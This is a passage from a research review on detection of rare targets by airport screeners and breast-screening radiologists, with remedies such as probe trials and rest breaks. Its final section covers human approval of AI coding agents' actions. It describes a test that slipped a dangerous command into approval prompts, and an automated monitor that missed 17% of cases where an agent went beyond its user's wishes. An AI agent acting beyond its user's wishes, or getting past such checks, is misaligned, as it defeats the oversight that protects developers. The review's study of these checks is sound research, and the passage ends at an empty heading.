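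The records give a hit rate for the fictitious threats but no proper false-alarm rate, because the software does not record whether a flagged bag without a fictitious threat contains a real forbidden item. Researchers instead use the share of all bags that screeners send for a manual search, which mixes false alarms with correct detections of knives and water bottles.

The inserted threats also make targets more common. At the airport in the study, they appeared in about 2.2% of images. Screeners missed about 14% of these threats, while laboratory volunteers missed roughly 40% of targets at a similar prevalence. Training, easier images or the habit of expecting a test may each explain part of this difference. Because no screener worked at 50% prevalence, the records don't show how much rarity raised the miss rate. Researchers have run separate trials to test whether projected threats make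 screeners better at finding real ones.

The records are more useful for studying time on watch. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) analysed them for airport shifts of up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, detection stayed steady when bags came slowly. When screeners handled more than 5.4 bags a minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the miss rate roughly doubled.

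Buser and colleagues found a similar pattern over longer periods. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport worked for up to an hour at a time in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes or so. Together they inspected more than 436,000 images. In the group with longer sessions, the hit rate held steady over time at low and average workloads but fell at high ones. The two groups' overall hit rates were nearly the same, at 85.5% and 85.7%.

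At every workload, screeners also decided slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. Fewer searches and fewer hits would together suggest a stricter criterion, but Buser and colleagues couldn't rule out a loss of sensitivity because they had no true false-alarm rate. They think screeners speed up to save effort, especially when there are many bags to screen.

Buser and colleagues measured workload as the number of images a screener had inspected per minute, which depends partly on the pace the airport imposes and partly on how quickly the screener works. A screener who grew impatient and rushed would show a high workload and a falling hit rate, even if the queue was no longer than usual.

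The longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes, and screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so those still working after 50 minutes were probably the ones who felt able to continue. Across the experiment, differences between individual screeners accounted for far more of the variation in detection than time and workload did.

### Undercover tests at checkpoints

In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got weapons and mock explosives through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Peltier and Becker cite miss rates of 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists in a passage about how often people miss rare targets.

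We can't tell from this figure whether rarity caused any of the misses, or how many, because nobody tested the same screeners on the same items when threats were common. A screener may miss a bomb at any prevalence if testers conceal it well enough.

Many of the failures may not have involved visual search. In one case described in Slashdot's *US Airport Screeners Missed 95% of Weapons, Explosives In Undercover Tests*, a screener patted down a tester who had set off an alarm but failed to find a fake explosive taped to the tester's back. The screener already had reason to expect something because of the alarm, so a general expectation that passengers are harmless does not explain that miss well.

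Jack Riley of the RAND Corporation argues in AirlineRatings' *Disturbing data* that such tests probably exaggerate the failure rate, because testers may know better than most people how to hide things. The 95% figure may therefore be higher than the share of ordinary passengers' weapons that get through. But a determined attacker might hide a weapon as well as a tester does, so the tests can still reveal a serious weakness in security.

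To measure the effect of rarity, testers would need to send the same concealed items through two streams of bags, one with few other threats and one with many, and record false alarms in both. Better records would also help. In *Aviation Security* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office urged the agency that runs the checkpoints to make sure its testing data were complete and to use them fully.

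### A million women's mammograms

The largest study of time on watch took place in English breast screening, where two specialists independently read each woman's mammograms, usually in lists of about 35 women. If both start at the top of the list and their attention fades, they will be least attentive for the same women. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested reversing the second reader's order, so that someone fresh would see every woman's images.

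A year-long trial at 46 screening centres covered more than a million women. Reversing the reading order made no difference to the number of cancers found. *Breast cancer detection rates of mammogram readers don't decline over time* (Medical Xpress, 2016) presents this as evidence against a vigilance decrement outside the laboratory.

By itself, the trial is weak evidence on that point, because reversing the order would have helped very little even if readers had declined sharply. Suppose that each reader misses 20% of cancers in the first half of a list and 30% in the second, that their misses are independent, and that the clinic finds any cancer that either reader flags. If both read in the same order, they jointly miss 4% of cancers in the first half and 9% in the second, an average of 6.5%. If they read in opposite orders, they jointly miss 6% throughout. Even with a decline of ten percentage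 points for each reader, reversing the order would therefore lower the clinic's miss rate by only half a point.

About 10,800 of the women had cancer, including those whose cancers were found within three years of screening. A rise of half a percentage point in the share of cancers found would mean about 27 more found in the group with reversed lists. The number of women with cancer could easily differ between the groups by more than that by chance.

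In 2024, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, looked for a decline directly. Using the time of each decision in the trial's records, they worked out how many women's mammograms each of 360 readers had examined since last pausing for at least 20 minutes. They used only decisions by the first reader, who could not have seen the other's opinion. Readers recalled fewer women and worked faster as they went on:

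| Women examined since the last break | Share recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

The number of cancers readers detected did not fall significantly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers become more accurate with time on the task, because they spare healthy women unnecessary tests without missing more cancers. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to 28,400 recalls.

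The evidence that readers miss no more cancers is less firm than this conclusion implies. For every five additional women, the odds that a reader would detect a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. This factor compounds, so after 100 women it implies about 4% fewer detected cancers, with an interval from 11% fewer to 2% more.

A study of Norwegian breast screening gives almost the same estimate, though Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe it as finding a small decline. It covered 610,104 women and 148 radiologists. Over the first 100 cases in a batch, detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. The study did not count missed cancers, and radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later, which would distort the comparison. The English study dealt with both problems. Its result is compatible with a 5% fall, so the two studies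 may not disagree.

A modest shift in criterion could explain both. English readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of a working day and 3.5% in cases 91 to 200. Under the standard model, a reader who catches 80% of cancers and becomes stricter by just enough to produce that change would then catch about 76%, or 5% fewer cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour a shift in criterion, together with a lower quitting threshold. They suggest that the shift reduced detections more in Norway because readers there were already stricter.

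Wolfe and Van Wert used the same two changes to explain the low-prevalence effect, but prevalence did not change during a batch. Readers were also unlikely to be learning how rare cancer is, since each has to read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year. Such learning would not explain why recall rates started at about 5% each working day and partly recovered after shorter breaks, because readers would hardly forget the rate of cancer overnight.

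Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked several other explanations. Recall rates and reading times fell whether readers went through a list forwards or backwards, so the fall was not due to women at the top of the list being more likely to need a recall. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length, so it is unlikely to be due to quick, strict readers doing all the long sessions.

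The results may not hold for every kind of breast imaging. In digital breast tomosynthesis, a newer method, a radiologist looks through hundreds of thin slices instead of four standard views. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports that the effect of fatigue on how often a radiologist recalls women for further tests may depend on the radiologist's experience.

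### Why detection holds up better at work

Declines over time have been clearer in tests than in most work records. In a 2007 laboratory study that Buser and colleagues describe, professional screeners searched bags for four hours. Their hits, false alarms and response times were all lower in the later hours than in the first, so they had become less willing to report a target. Detection also dropped over time in experiments with medical images that contained unusually many lesions.

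One likely reason is that screeners and radiologists control their own pace at work, so a few seconds of inattention need not lead to a miss. English readers could also choose when to take a break, and if they stopped when they got tired, the records contain few decisions by exhausted readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers choose the length of their sessions, up to about 200 women, but we can't tell from the records what would happen if managers made everyone read that many.

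The pattern at airports fits this explanation. Detection fell when bags came quickly, when screeners have the least freedom to look again. The wartime radar operators couldn't look again at a blip that had vanished, and their detection dropped after 30 to 45 minutes. But transient signals don't always lead to a decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a later study that mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data and found no decline, although it had only 16 operators.

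Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also point to a "laboratory effect", in which radiologists perform differently in studies than in clinical practice. In their view, people in a test have less reason to stay alert because they know that no patient will suffer if they miss a cancer. The same effect complicates the mammogram experiment's comparison of the clinic with the test session, in which radiologists knew they were being tested and did better.

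Ordinary work records cannot provide a similar check on laboratory findings about the low-prevalence effect, because targets are rare in all of them. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting the same old mammograms into both routine screening and the second examinations of women whom a radiologist has recalled. Cancer is much more common at the second stage, and the readers know it, so this would compare low and high prevalence while every decision still seemed to concern a real patient.

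## Trials of ways to offset rarity

A remedy for the low-prevalence effect can raise sensitivity, or it can just relax the criterion, which increases both hits and false alarms. Researchers have tried slowing people down, adding a second searcher, making targets seem more common and changing the question people answer.

### Slower searches and second searchers

*Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* describes how Wolfe's group tested whether slowing people down would help them find rare weapons in simulated baggage, since people may miss rare targets because they stop looking too soon. In a "speeding ticket" condition, people got a warning when they answered "absent" too quickly compared with the time they usually took to find a target. The warnings slowed "absent" answers by about 0.7 seconds, but people still missed 40% of the rare weapons, the same share as without warnings.

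The group also had two people search the same bags independently. If each person misses 40% of the weapons and their errors are unrelated, both should miss the same weapon only 16% of the time. Together, the two missed only slightly fewer weapons than one person did alone, because they tended to miss the same ones.

A second search helps most when the first searcher's error was random. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that errors were almost entirely random when targets were clearly visible, but that people missed hard-to-see targets more consistently. A second screener may therefore catch a clearly visible knife that the first missed, but not one that is hard to see. Results on double searching conflict. Becker and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips in which double searching did reduce the low-prevalence effect, but they warn that paying two people for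 every search may be too expensive.

Showing half of each display at a time, to encourage a more thorough search, also failed.

### Bursts of frequent targets

One remedy from the 2007 experiments did work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the design. People practised on 300 bags, half of them with a weapon, then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half of them with a weapon, and gave feedback during each burst. People missed weapons no more often between bursts than during them.

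This result may seem odd, since feedback after every trial usually goes with a larger low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues explain that people got feedback only during the bursts when weapons were common, so they relied on those bursts to judge how common weapons were overall, and nothing corrected that impression during the long stretches in between.

False alarms rose along with hits, and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. The remedy also adds work. It required 40 extra bags for every 100 real ones, and the bursts have to be repeated because the effect of each wears off within a few dozen trials.

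The resemblance between common and rare targets also matters. In the 2007 experiments, a common tool helped people find a rare one, but a water bottle in 44% of the displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

### Probe trials scattered among real ones

Becker and colleagues tested whether the extra targets could come one at a time instead of in bursts. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among misshapen Ls. Each student searched one set of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another such set with 50 extra displays added. For about half the students, the extra displays came in a single burst in the middle, and 25 of them contained a T. For the other students, all 50 contained a T and appeared at random points. After each extra display, the screen showed whether there had been a T and, if so, marked it with a red circle.

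The researchers counted only answers to the real displays. Students found more of the real Ts with either kind of insertion, by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattered probes have practical advantages. They never take a searcher away from real work for long, and a supervisor could use them to see when someone's performance dips.

A second experiment tested whether probes of one kind help people find targets of another kind. Each of 160 students looked for a T or an O, and each letter appeared in 10% of the 150 real displays. The researchers added 50 probes in various mixtures. Detection improved most for a letter when all the probes contained it, and did not improve when none did.

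These gains follow how often each letter appeared in the whole stream. When a letter received all 50 probes, its share of displays rose from 10% to 32.5%. When it received none, its share fell to 7.5% because the probes increased the total number of displays. Similarly, if a checkpoint used only guns as probes, explosives would make up a slightly smaller share of what its screeners saw.

The third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students, with one letter supplying 80% of the probes and the other 20%. The hit rate rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them. The share of targets that students missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for most of the gain. On displays with no target, students inspected about 17 of the 24 items with or without probes, so they weren't searching more thoroughly. But for roughly the first dozen glances, they favoured items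 that resembled the more common probe.

More thorough searching may still play some part. In the three experiments without eye tracking, students took 0.13 to 0.23 seconds longer to answer "absent" when there were probes. Becker and colleagues suggest that students who knew a camera was tracking their eyes may have searched carefully in both conditions.

The last experiment tested whether probes need feedback. With probes, the 81 students' hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter probed more often. It rose from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter, which could be chance. The benefit of probes did not differ detectably between students who got feedback on them and those who didn't. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common.

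That is a reasonable reading, though they inferred rather than measured how common the targets seemed. Without feedback, a probe looks like any other display with a target, so this part of the experiment just compared a search at 20% prevalence with one at 40%. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because students who got none missed about 30% of the probes, and a missed probe can't make targets seem more common.

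Becker and colleagues think probes may have improved sensitivity, because hits rose and false alarms didn't. But false alarms were so rare that this is weak evidence. If students in the last experiment began with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a pure shift in criterion large enough to explain their extra hits would raise that rate to about 1.5%, or less than one additional false alarm per student. The eye tracking is more persuasive, since looking at more of the targets is a real improvement in search.

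### Inserted cases compared with a second reader

Breast screening already spends effort on a second reader, so Chen and Howe asked whether inserted cases would be a better use of it. They compared two schemes in a simulation with untrained volunteers, in which 4% of the images contained a target:

- **Double reading.** Two people read every image, and a reviewer settled any disagreement.
- **Inserted cases.** One person read each image. The effort this saved went into extra images that always held a target, enough to raise overall prevalence to 44%. Readers got feedback on the extra images only. Reviewers then checked every real image that a reader had flagged, and a flag stood if either of two reviewers agreed.

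Raising target prevalence to 44% takes about 71 inserted images for every 100 real ones. Chen and Howe told the people reading the images that the insertions were there to make targets more common, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. The readers still became more willing to report a target, so knowing that the extra targets were fake evidently didn't cancel the effect of seeing so many.

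When the targets were letters on a noisy background, inserted cases probably led to more hits than double reading. Chen and Howe put the odds of a real increase in hits at about nine to one, but the odds that sensitivity had risen at only about three to one.

The second experiment used fuzzy pale discs as tumours and sharp-edged discs as harmless growths. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe advised against trying the scheme in a clinic.

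Only 14 people served as first readers, so the trial could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity. The schemes also differed in that, with inserted cases, a suspicion rejected by one reviewer went to another, which may have let more false alarms through. Still, the contrast with Becker's experiments makes sense. A T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, so drawing people's eyes to more T-like shapes adds few false alarms. A fuzzy disc is hard to identify even when someone is looking at it, and a reader who expects more tumours will also see them in harmless patches.

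### Projected threats as a remedy

Airports use threat image projection mainly to train and monitor screeners. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score on the inserted fictitious threats falls below a set standard must take remedial training. This use does not establish whether the insertions also help screeners find real weapons.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues cite a finding by Catchpole and colleagues that detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also said that it made the job more engaging. But a comparison between airports can't easily separate the effect of seeing more threats from that of getting more training or knowing that someone is monitoring their performance.

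Some researchers, including Cutler and Paddock (2009), think the benefit of threat image projection may depend on its settings, such as which threats are in the image library, how often they appear and what screeners are told about the ones they miss. Outsiders can't easily test this because the US authorities restrict access to the performance data.

Becker's results give two reasons to expect a smaller benefit at airports. Probes made up a sixth to a quarter of the displays in those experiments, while projected threats appeared in about 2.2% of images at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. Airports also have to divide their insertions among many kinds of threat. But real bombs are so rare that even a few fictitious ones multiply the number a screener sees. If people respond to how likely a target is, as the 2005 results suggest, this increase could matter a good deal.

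Becker and colleagues suggest that using varied weapons as probes might prompt screeners to think of weapons in general, which might help them detect kinds that no probe resembles. Nobody has yet shown this with probe trials.

### False feedback and motivation

False feedback can also make targets seem more common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2012 experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people searched for a letter and got mostly accurate feedback. The feedback was false on 20% of the displays without a target, so people believed they had missed more targets than they had. At 2% prevalence, this would make nearly 22% of displays seem to hold a target. People missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms. They also earned and lost points for their answers, so the feedback may not explain the whole effect.

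*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* (2025) removed the points. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass added. One group got no feedback. Another read four times during the session that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. A third group read that they were missing about 16%.

People who believed they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than those without feedback, but they also raised more false alarms. Their criterion had relaxed, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Praise made no detectable difference. In a further experiment, the researchers falsely told people that they were doing badly on both kinds of error, hoping to reduce both, but misses did not fall and false alarms rose.

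A hospital or airport could hardly keep up such a deception for long, but it might not need to, because it could truthfully give the same message to a screener who misses 40% of the inserted threats. These experiments did not test whether true feedback would have the same effect, and it would probably cause the same rise in false alarms.

The paper also tested appeals to motivation. Having people sign a pledge to do their best reduced the low-prevalence effect when they searched for letters but not when they searched mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the mammogram task reduced missed cancers. Students may have needed that reminder more than radiologists would, since radiologists already know why a missed cancer matters. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher pay for rare targets can also help.

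Being watched might also make people more careful. Miyazaki (2015) tested this in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*. According to Becker and colleagues, filming improved detection overall but did not shrink the difference in detection between rare and common targets. An employer might still want to film workers for the overall improvement.

### Picking the most suspicious item

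In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the item in each display that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. With ordinary instructions, people missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare. The researchers couldn't detect this effect with the new instructions, which required no training, in any of three experiments, each with about 40 adults.

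Requiring people to pick an item from every bag does not establish whether that item is a target. They have to pick a harmless item from every harmless bag, so at 1% prevalence 99 of every 100 picks are wrong. Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) therefore had people first pick the most target-like item and then say whether it was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect returned in that yes-or-no answer.

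This fits the idea that people demand stronger evidence when targets are rare. They can find the most suspicious object in a bag and then decide it is harmless. Similarity search may still be useful where a more reliable check can follow, such as a chemical test of the chosen object. A second person's opinion may help less, because that person also knows that nearly every pick is harmless.

### What the extra hits cost

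A screener with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1 catches 50% of weapons and flags 2.3% of harmless bags. A remedy that lowers the criterion to 0.5 raises those figures to 69% and 6.7%. In 10,000 bags at 1% prevalence, the screener then finds 19 more weapons and orders about 440 more needless searches, or 23 for each additional weapon. At 0.1% prevalence, there are about 230 more needless searches for each additional weapon. A remedy that raised d′ to 2.5 without changing the false-alarm rate would also raise the share of weapons caught to 69%, but with no additional needless searches.

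False feedback is the clearest example of trading more false alarms for more hits. Inserted cases had the same effect in Chen and Howe's simulation with fuzzy discs, as did the bursts of 2007. At 1% prevalence, the imaginary screener's extra searches are worthwhile if missing a weapon is more than 23 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, and most airports would presumably say it is. Extra false alarms are harder to justify in breast screening, because each one frightens a healthy woman and takes up a specialist's time.

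Chen and Howe report that bursts also raised sensitivity among cytologists in 2011 and newly trained airport screeners in 2013. They suggest that bursts can only restore sensitivity lost to rarity, and that rarity had lowered it in those two groups but not among the volunteers of 2007. Rarity did not reliably lower sensitivity in the pooled search experiments, so most searchers would have little to regain.

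Scattered probes have the strongest evidence of improving detection itself, but only for targets that resemble the probes and are easy to recognise once seen. An organisation would need to know what its rare targets look like to make good probes, so probes would not help it detect threats nobody has thought of.

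## Rest breaks, task rotation and shift limits

Bursts and probe trials are meant to offset rarity, whereas the usual remedy for the vigilance decrement is to give people breaks. Mackworth had some of his observers alternate half an hour of watching the clock with half an hour of rest. They did about as well in their later spells as in their first, unlike those who watched for two hours without a break.

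That schedule is expensive because a post that must always be staffed needs two people. It would cost less if a much shorter break worked as well, or if observers could do another useful job instead of resting.

### Short rests and changes of task

In 2011, Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported that two brief interruptions prevented the decline. They gave 84 people a repetitive 50-minute computer task. One group memorised four digits beforehand and had to respond if any of them appeared, which happened twice. A second group memorised the digits but never saw them during the task, a third saw them but had to ignore them, and a fourth did only the main task. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find*, performance held steady only in the first group. Lleras thinks people lose track of a constant goal much as they stop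 noticing the clothes on their skin, and that briefly dropping the goal renews it.

A larger experiment did not find this benefit. In Helton and Russell's (2012) *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, 498 people did a visual vigilance task, some with brief switches to another task. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by similar amounts with or without the switches, and the groups reported similar amounts of unrelated thought. The 2011 result came from only about 21 people per group, so a supervisor shouldn't count on a brief switch to keep anyone alert.

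Longer breaks have better support. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, showed students a small oval 50 times a minute and asked them to press a key when it appeared slightly further from the centre of the screen than usual. This task was hard enough to produce a decline within minutes. In the larger of two experiments, 521 students watched for about 3.5 minutes, spent 1.8 minutes on one of five activities, then watched for another 1.8 minutes. Helton and Russell measured sensitivity with A′, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination:

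| Activity between watches | A′ just before | A′ just after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Continuing the same watch | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

A′ had averaged 0.900 at the start, so a rest of less than two minutes restored all the lost accuracy. Speed recovered much less. Responses slowed from about 505 to 557 milliseconds before the rest and still took 545 milliseconds afterwards.

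The duration of the recovery is unknown because testing stopped 1.8 minutes after the rest ended. In the smaller experiment, with 266 students, testing stopped after less than a minute. Either recovery could have faded soon afterwards, so these results don't show how often airport screeners need a break.

The resting students saw a countdown to the end of their break. Helton and Russell suggest that some earlier breaks failed because people didn't know when the task would resume. Someone who has to keep checking the screen for the restart still has to sustain their attention during the break.

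Helton and Russell had predicted that an activity would help less the more it had in common with the watch. Their prediction allowed two of the 120 possible rankings of the five activities, and the results for accuracy and for speed each matched one of them. The matches are weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because almost anyone would expect resting to come first and continuing to come last. With those two places fixed, remembering letters had a one-in-three chance of coming second by luck.

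Other researchers have found more benefit in switching to different work. Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016) reported in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* that even a demanding task in the middle of a watch can reduce the decline in vigilance.

*Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki) compared two kinds of break in 45 students doing the SART, in which people press a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some students watched a three-minute film of landscapes, some did a different attention test, and the rest carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only in those who carried on. Only the different test gave a statistically significant advantage over carrying on, but with 13 to 17 students per group, the study can't show much about which break works better. Students in all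 three groups reported more mind wandering as the session continued, so a short break can protect accuracy without stopping thoughts from drifting.

### An hour of X-ray screening with and without breaks

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the effects of breaks and threat rarity in one experiment with 71 professional screeners at a European airport. The screeners spent 60 minutes searching X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives and homemade bombs, with up to 12 seconds per bag. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without breaks. Everyone did the test twice, three to five weeks apart. Threats appeared in 50% of the bags in one session and 12.5% in the other.

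As usual, when threats were less common, screeners caught a smaller share of them, raised fewer false alarms and spent less time on each bag. Breaks had no detectable effect on hits, false alarms, sensitivity or the criterion. Breaks and prevalence didn't interact detectably either, so there was no sign that breaks made rarity less harmful.

Breaks had little chance to help, because performance did not decline in the group that worked straight through. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because screeners were getting used to the test. Buser and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have confirmed a drop of two percentage points in the hit rate, about the size of the drop that airport records had shown during busy periods. Threats were also several times as common in the test as at a checkpoint, even with projected threats included.

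The low-prevalence effect took time to develop. Between the first and second 20 minutes, screeners became stricter about reporting a threat when one bag in eight had one, and less strict when half did. After that, their criterion for reporting a threat stayed steady. Buser and colleagues had told the screeners how common threats would be, but they seemed to need to experience the rate before fully adjusting to it. They adjusted in much the same way with and without ten-minute breaks, so the breaks did not noticeably undo what they had learned.

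Feedback may have strengthened the effect. After each bag that contained a threat, screeners learned whether they had answered correctly. No message appeared after a harmless bag, so a screener who had flagged one could infer that it was a false alarm.

The test also exposed a problem with d′. By that measure, screeners became better at telling threats from harmless items when threats were rare, even though they spent less time on each bag. Buser and colleagues find this implausible. They think bags with threats vary more in how suspicious they look than harmless bags do, so the two bell curves of signal detection theory have different widths. A related measure, dₐ, allows for this, and rarity had no detectable effect on it. But Buser and colleagues had estimated the widths by assuming that rarity changes only the criterion, so this result can't independently confirm that sensitivity stayed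 the same.

Screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, although Sterchi (2023), in *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening?*, describes the difference as small. Buser and colleagues cite an experiment with students that found no difference in detection between five-minute breaks, ten-minute breaks and breaks taken whenever the students liked.

In the four-month airport trial, however, screeners who could work for up to an hour at a time were no more distressed than colleagues who kept to the usual 20 minutes or so, and felt more engaged (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*). On average, the 15 who answered a questionnaire about session length found it hard to continue after about 39 minutes and thought 32 minutes ideal. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions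 of 30 to 40 minutes. The screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the results support allowing longer sessions more than requiring them.

### Limits in law and custom

Under Regulation 2015/1998, people screening cabin baggage at European airports "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" (quoted in Schwaninger and Hardmeier, 2018). They must then stay away from the images for at least ten minutes. Buser describes the 20-minute limit as still in force in 2023.

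Screeners can do other work during the ten minutes. They usually help passengers prepare their bags, staff the metal detector or search bags by hand. The rule therefore loses much less working time than Mackworth's schedule. Three people can keep two X-ray machines running and do other work in between. Rotation is harder when screeners view the images in a room away from the checkpoint, because they lose time walking back and forth, so airports with such rooms want longer sessions.

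Little direct evidence supports the 20-minute figure. Buser and colleagues say it is more than two decades old and probably came from vigilance research on other tasks, but their source for this is a conversation with an airport security expert. In the classic vigilance experiments, detection did often fall within about 20 minutes, but the signals were fleeting, unlike a bag image.

The rule also sets the same time limit regardless of pace. In airport records, detection fell over a session mainly when screeners were handling many bags a minute. A fixed limit may therefore be too long when traffic is heavy and needlessly short when it is light. Shortening sessions as traffic increases would fit those records better.

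US airport screeners also rotate between X-ray images, bag searches, document checks and pat-downs, and sometimes rest for 30 minutes every two or three hours, according to the blog Right Attitudes (2020). A blog is weak evidence of official policy, and the practice doesn't show that those intervals are the right ones.

For cervical smears, US law limits the number of slides a person examines rather than the length of a session. Under 42 CFR 493.1274, one person may examine at most 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may examine up to 50. At the maximum rate, each slide gets an average of 4.8 minutes.

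Congress tightened the law on medical laboratories in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked technicians were rushing through smears and missing cancers. The cap on daily slides seems to be based more on the response to that scandal and on expert judgement than on experiments comparing error rates at different workloads. It makes sense as a protection against rushing, since someone who has to finish 200 slides in a day will be tempted to cut each search short. But a technician can stay within the cap and still work for hours without a break.

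### Why rest leaves the criterion strict

Breaks, task rotation and shift limits don't make targets more common. A screener who returns from a break sees the same stream of bags and remembers how rarely one contains a weapon. A false alarm would also hold up the queue as much as it did earlier. If sensitivity was intact and only attention had lapsed, a rested screener has no reason to demand less evidence before reporting a weapon.

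The screener with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1 catches 50 of every 100 weapons when paying attention. If the screener's attention lapses a fifth of the time by the end of a long session, the number caught falls to 40. A break that ends the lapses brings it back to 50. The screener still misses the other 50 because the images don't provide enough evidence to meet such a strict criterion. The screener would catch some of them with a less strict criterion, but rest alone is unlikely to make the criterion less strict.

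Chen and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support. They analysed their results with a *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. Students who watched the landscape film gathered evidence for holding back on a 3 about as fast afterwards as before, while this rate fell in students who had carried on with the task. The film did not change the distance between the boundaries, which reflects how much evidence people want before giving either answer. So rest seemed to preserve how well students took in the digits without making them more cautious. But this distance isn't quite a criterion, because it doesn't measure a preference for one answer over the other. In this model, such a preference would appear mainly as a starting point closer to one boundary, and Chen and colleagues did not report whether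 the film changed that.

In English breast screening, recall rates partly recovered after breaks, which suggests that rest can still relax a criterion that has become stricter during a session. A break may undo the strictness that builds up over hours of reading but leave the strictness that comes from knowing cancer is rare.

An airport could try to treat both effects during each ten-minute break by ending it with a burst of practice bags, half of them containing a weapon. In the 2007 experiments, however, the effect of such a burst wore off within a few dozen trials, or roughly ten minutes at five bags a minute. The screener would probably return to a strict criterion about halfway through the next 20-minute session.

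## Studies of people checking AI agents' actions

Research on people who check AI agents is much newer than research on screeners and radiologists, with most experiments dating from 2026. Anthropic published the largest in August, when it announced that *auto mode*, an automated check of each proposed action, would replace approval prompts as the default in its coding agent Claude Code. Because the company was defending a decision about its own product, the experiment's design deserves close scrutiny.

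### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

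Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that testers refused.

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. Testers clearly missed most of the dangerous commands, but the experiment can't show how much the commands' rarity contributed, because every tester got exactly one. To measure a low-prevalence effect, Anthropic would have needed a second group that got the same command in a session where many other prompts were also dangerous.

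Anthropic also doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't work out their sensitivity or criterion. People who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would catch just as many dangerous commands without recognising any of them.

Some testers may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway, because the code wasn't theirs and wiping a test environment wouldn't hurt them. Developers have more to lose, and they know their own projects well enough to notice an odd command. On the other hand, testers who know that someone is evaluating them may be unusually careful. The 13.6% is therefore weak evidence of how often developers would refuse the same command in their own work.

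The comparison with auto mode also leaves out harmless commands. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives figures for both kinds of error. The version it describes blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

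### Why refusals fell during a session

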